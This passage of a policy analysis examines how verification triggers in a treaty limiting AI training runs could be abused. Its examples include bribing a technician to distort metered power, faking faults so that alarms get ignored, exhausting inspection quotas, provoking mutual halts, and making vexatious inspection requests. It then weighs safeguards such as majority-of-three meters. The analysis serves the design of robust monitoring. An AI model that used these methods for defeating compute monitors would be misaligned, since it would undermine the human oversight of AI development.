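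Suppose a company in A is doing a declared, lawful training run on 20,000 chips, which draw 28 megawatts. A competitor bribes a technician to adjust the transformers that scale down the current before it reaches the meter, and the meter now shows 35 megawatts. That is 25 per cent above the declared figure, so the trigger goes off after seven days. If the run then stops for 14 days, the idle chips cost the company about $20 million and the competitor gains two weeks. The competitor could be in B, in a third country or in A.

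Tamper-evident data would not expose this, because the seals and fingerprints would protect an accurate record of a false current. Re-running the logged work would not clear the company either. It would show that the work was genuine, but the log would still account for only 28 of the 35 megawatts. The energy trigger is even easier to set off falsely, because a meter that reads 2 megawatts too high will do it in 83 days.

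A second meter, placed elsewhere on the supply line and run by different people, could expose the fake within minutes. The agreement would need a rule for what happens when the meters disagree. Suppose anyone who tries to corrupt a meter has a 10 per cent chance of success, independently for each meter. The table shows how often a saboteur could cause a false alarm and how often a cheating operator could suppress a real one.

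| Rule for setting off the trigger | Saboteur succeeds | Cheating operator succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One meter | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two meters must be over the line | 1% | 19% |
| Either of two meters is enough | 19% | 1% |
| Two of three meters must be over the line | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring two meters to agree makes real cheating nearly twice as likely to go undetected as it would be with one. Requiring a majority of three protects against both false alarms and missed cheating. These figures don't hold if one supplier made all three meters or one technician has access to all of them.

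Scher and colleagues' draft has operators switch off chips that the technical body cannot vouch for. A saboteur might therefore be able to stop a competitor just by breaking the monitoring equipment, without any convincing fake evidence.

A cheating state could also fake faults at its own sites. If A's meters seemed to fail innocently a dozen times, B's officials might dismiss the next alarm as another fault, and A could then start a forbidden training run. Automatic obligations are a partial defence, because inspectors would come even if B's officials had stopped taking the alarms seriously.

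### Harassment within the rules

B cannot lawfully raise the power draw at A's site, so a trigger based on metered power is hard to use for harassment. Harassment is easier when B can supply the trigger itself, such as a satellite image, an informant's report or a formal question.

Under the nuclear test ban treaty, a state would have 48 hours to answer another state's direct request for clarification. The requesting state could also raise the question through the Executive Council, much as states can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chalmers and Wingo warn that such requests may be vexatious.

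Repeated inspections would be a heavier burden. If B used all 20 of the challenge inspections that Scher and colleagues' draft allows in a year, and each lasted the 84 hours that the Chemical Weapons Convention permits, inspectors would be at work in A for 70 days. Without a separate limit for each site, all 70 could fall on one company. The inspections would also strain the monitoring body's budget. In the fictional case that Tucker's experts discussed, a single challenge inspection with 30 inspectors left the chemical weapons agency so short of money that it had to cut its routine inspections.

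B might also ask for access in the hope that A would refuse. According to The Irish Times' *America 'exploited' UN Iraq arms inspectors*, Ekeus said in 2002 that the United States and other powers had exploited the UN teams in Iraq, and that at times someone had created crises that could have become grounds for military action. He was unclear about which incidents had happened while he was in charge. If a missed deadline brings automatic penalties, B has a reason to demand access to the one room that A cannot open. Listing the rooms and tests beforehand would prevent this, but the list would go out of date whenever A rebuilt part of the site.

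A state can also exploit an annual quota on inspections, which is the obvious safeguard. If the quota covered inspections triggered by a meter, a state with a quota of 20 could cause 20 harmless anomalies by March and then cheat for the rest of the year. The quota should therefore apply only to inspections that a rival requests, and an inspection that finds a violation should not count towards it.

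### Forcing a halt on both sides

Suppose country B is behind country A, and any trigger halts large training runs in both. B can stop A's runs by breaking a seal in one of its own data centres, without having to bribe anyone in A.

Each halt costs B less than it costs A. If A is training on 50,000 chips and B on 10,000, a 14-day halt at $3 a chip-hour costs A about $50 million and B about $10 million. The damage to A's lead probably matters more than the money. While training is paused, B can study A's published research, learn from the models A has released and build more data centres. If B closes the gap by one week during each two-week halt, four halts in a year would cut a 13-week lead to nine weeks.

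Daley notes that a country expecting to fall behind may welcome monitoring for a similar reason. The leading country would have good reason to reject mutual halts.

Danger indicators create this problem even if nobody misbehaves, because the leader's models will usually be the first to reach a dangerous ability. If A leads, B would want a low threshold, and A could not tell whether B feared the technology or wanted to catch up.

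The simplest safeguard is to halt only the side whose site set off the alarm, so that B can't stop A's work by breaking its own seal. But B would then gain more from faking a reading at A's site, because A would have to stop while B continued. Under a mutual halt, B would have to stop too.

A and B could limit both temptations by using one-sided halts for compliance anomalies and mutual halts only for danger indicators that both countries' evaluators confirm. But that would give the leader a veto, because its evaluators could simply fail to find the danger. A and B could instead drop joint confirmation and require the state whose site caused a mutual halt to wait an extra week before restarting, although a state that was far behind might accept the delay.

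### What the safeguards cost in time

Most of these protections bring back some of the delay that triggers are meant to remove.

| Safeguard | Abuse it limits most | How an abuser gets round it | Where it adds delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident data | Altered records | Distort the current before it reaches the meter | Checking seals after an alarm |
| Two independent sources | Faked readings | Corrupt both | Minutes for a second meter, up to four days for a re-run |
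| Annual quotas | Harassment | Use up the quota early | Once the quota is gone, the states must negotiate access |
| Charging whoever caused a false trigger | Harassment and faked readings | Hide the evidence, or treat the charge as a price | Before access, if the states must first agree who pays |
| One-sided halts | Provoked mutual halts | Fake a reading at the rival's site | If the states dispute whose fault the alarm was |
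| Review by a neutral panel | Bad-faith use of any trigger | Refuse to accept the ruling | Days, if the panel rules before the step starts |

A financial penalty deters abuse only if investigators can identify the culprit. If they trace one faked reading in four, the penalty must be more than four times what the faker gained, and a two-week advantage over a leading developer could be worth far more than the $20 million in idle chips. Harassment is easier to penalize because B's name is on each request. But a high penalty would also deter B from reporting a real suspicion that it could not prove.

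The drawbacks of a neutral panel depend on when it acts. If a panel had 48 hours to confirm each trigger before A had to act, the last disclosure deadline at A's site would move to day 13, about 31 hours after a hidden run on 20,000 chips had passed the limit. A panel that reviewed the case afterwards would cause no delay and could award compensation for idle chips, but it couldn't undo the disclosure of secrets to B's inspectors. It therefore makes sense for the panel to review steps that might expose secrets before they are taken, and to deal with financial losses afterwards.

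It would also be hard to find neutral members. Daley suggests that a panel that both sides trust could do sensitive technical assessments, keeping its methods confidential but publishing its conclusions. He accepts that this fails if the parties do not trust the panel. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the Executive Council reviews any sabotage, seizure or strike that a state carries out to stop another's forbidden AI work. If this review requires consensus, as a challenge inspection does, the United States and China could each block a finding that they had misused the power.

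### Judgement or fixed criteria

Some argue that automatic triggers invite more abuse because they remove the people who would notice bad faith. A diplomat can see that a trigger was met a week before a rival's major release and ask who benefits, but a formula only compares two numbers. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets its Executive Council stop an abusive inspection request. In 2020 the president of the Security Council rejected the US attempt to use snapback, the process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran. If any notice had been enough to start that process, the sanctions might have returned five years earlier than they did, at the demand of a government that had already left the nuclear deal.

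Those who prefer fixed criteria reply that officials who choose whom to accuse can spare their friends and pursue their enemies. The inspections in Iraq partly support this view. UNMOVIC's review noted that inspectors could go anywhere at any time but also had to respect Iraq's sovereignty, and that this left each side room to argue. It recommended a specific mandate, adjusted as circumstances change, because both sides will probably exploit loose language. Fixed criteria also make an inspection harder to dismiss as political, because the inspected state has already agreed to them. In 2002 the US official John Bolton, quoted by Tucker, complained that some governments treated challenge inspections as an abuse of political power.

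But a government could reintroduce selective treatment during the negotiations by pressing for thresholds that its rival's data centres are more likely to cross than its own.

The spying in Iraq does not settle the question. Fixed criteria might have limited the steering of inspections that Ekeus complained about. But by Gellman's account, most of the American espionage ran through the routine monitoring system, which did not require an accusation against Iraq. UNMOVIC also cautioned that its lessons came from a system the Security Council had imposed after a war, and that many might not apply elsewhere.

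Whether a trigger should be automatic or subject to review depends on what sets it off. When two of three independent meters are over the agreed limit, an official's judgement adds little. But anyone can invent an informant's report, so somebody has to decide whether it is credible. The parties could give a small technical group 12 hours to reject such a report. If the group did not decide in time, the inspection would go ahead. A capability test falls between the two, because it produces a number but the developer may control how hard the testers try.

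Automatic triggers depend on meters that are hard to tamper with. If one country's intelligence service could fake a reading whenever it liked, automatic triggers would be worse than leaving the decision to officials, because the other country would have no one to appeal to. Before signing, the two governments could test the meters by building a dummy site and paying teams from both countries to try to set off a false alarm.
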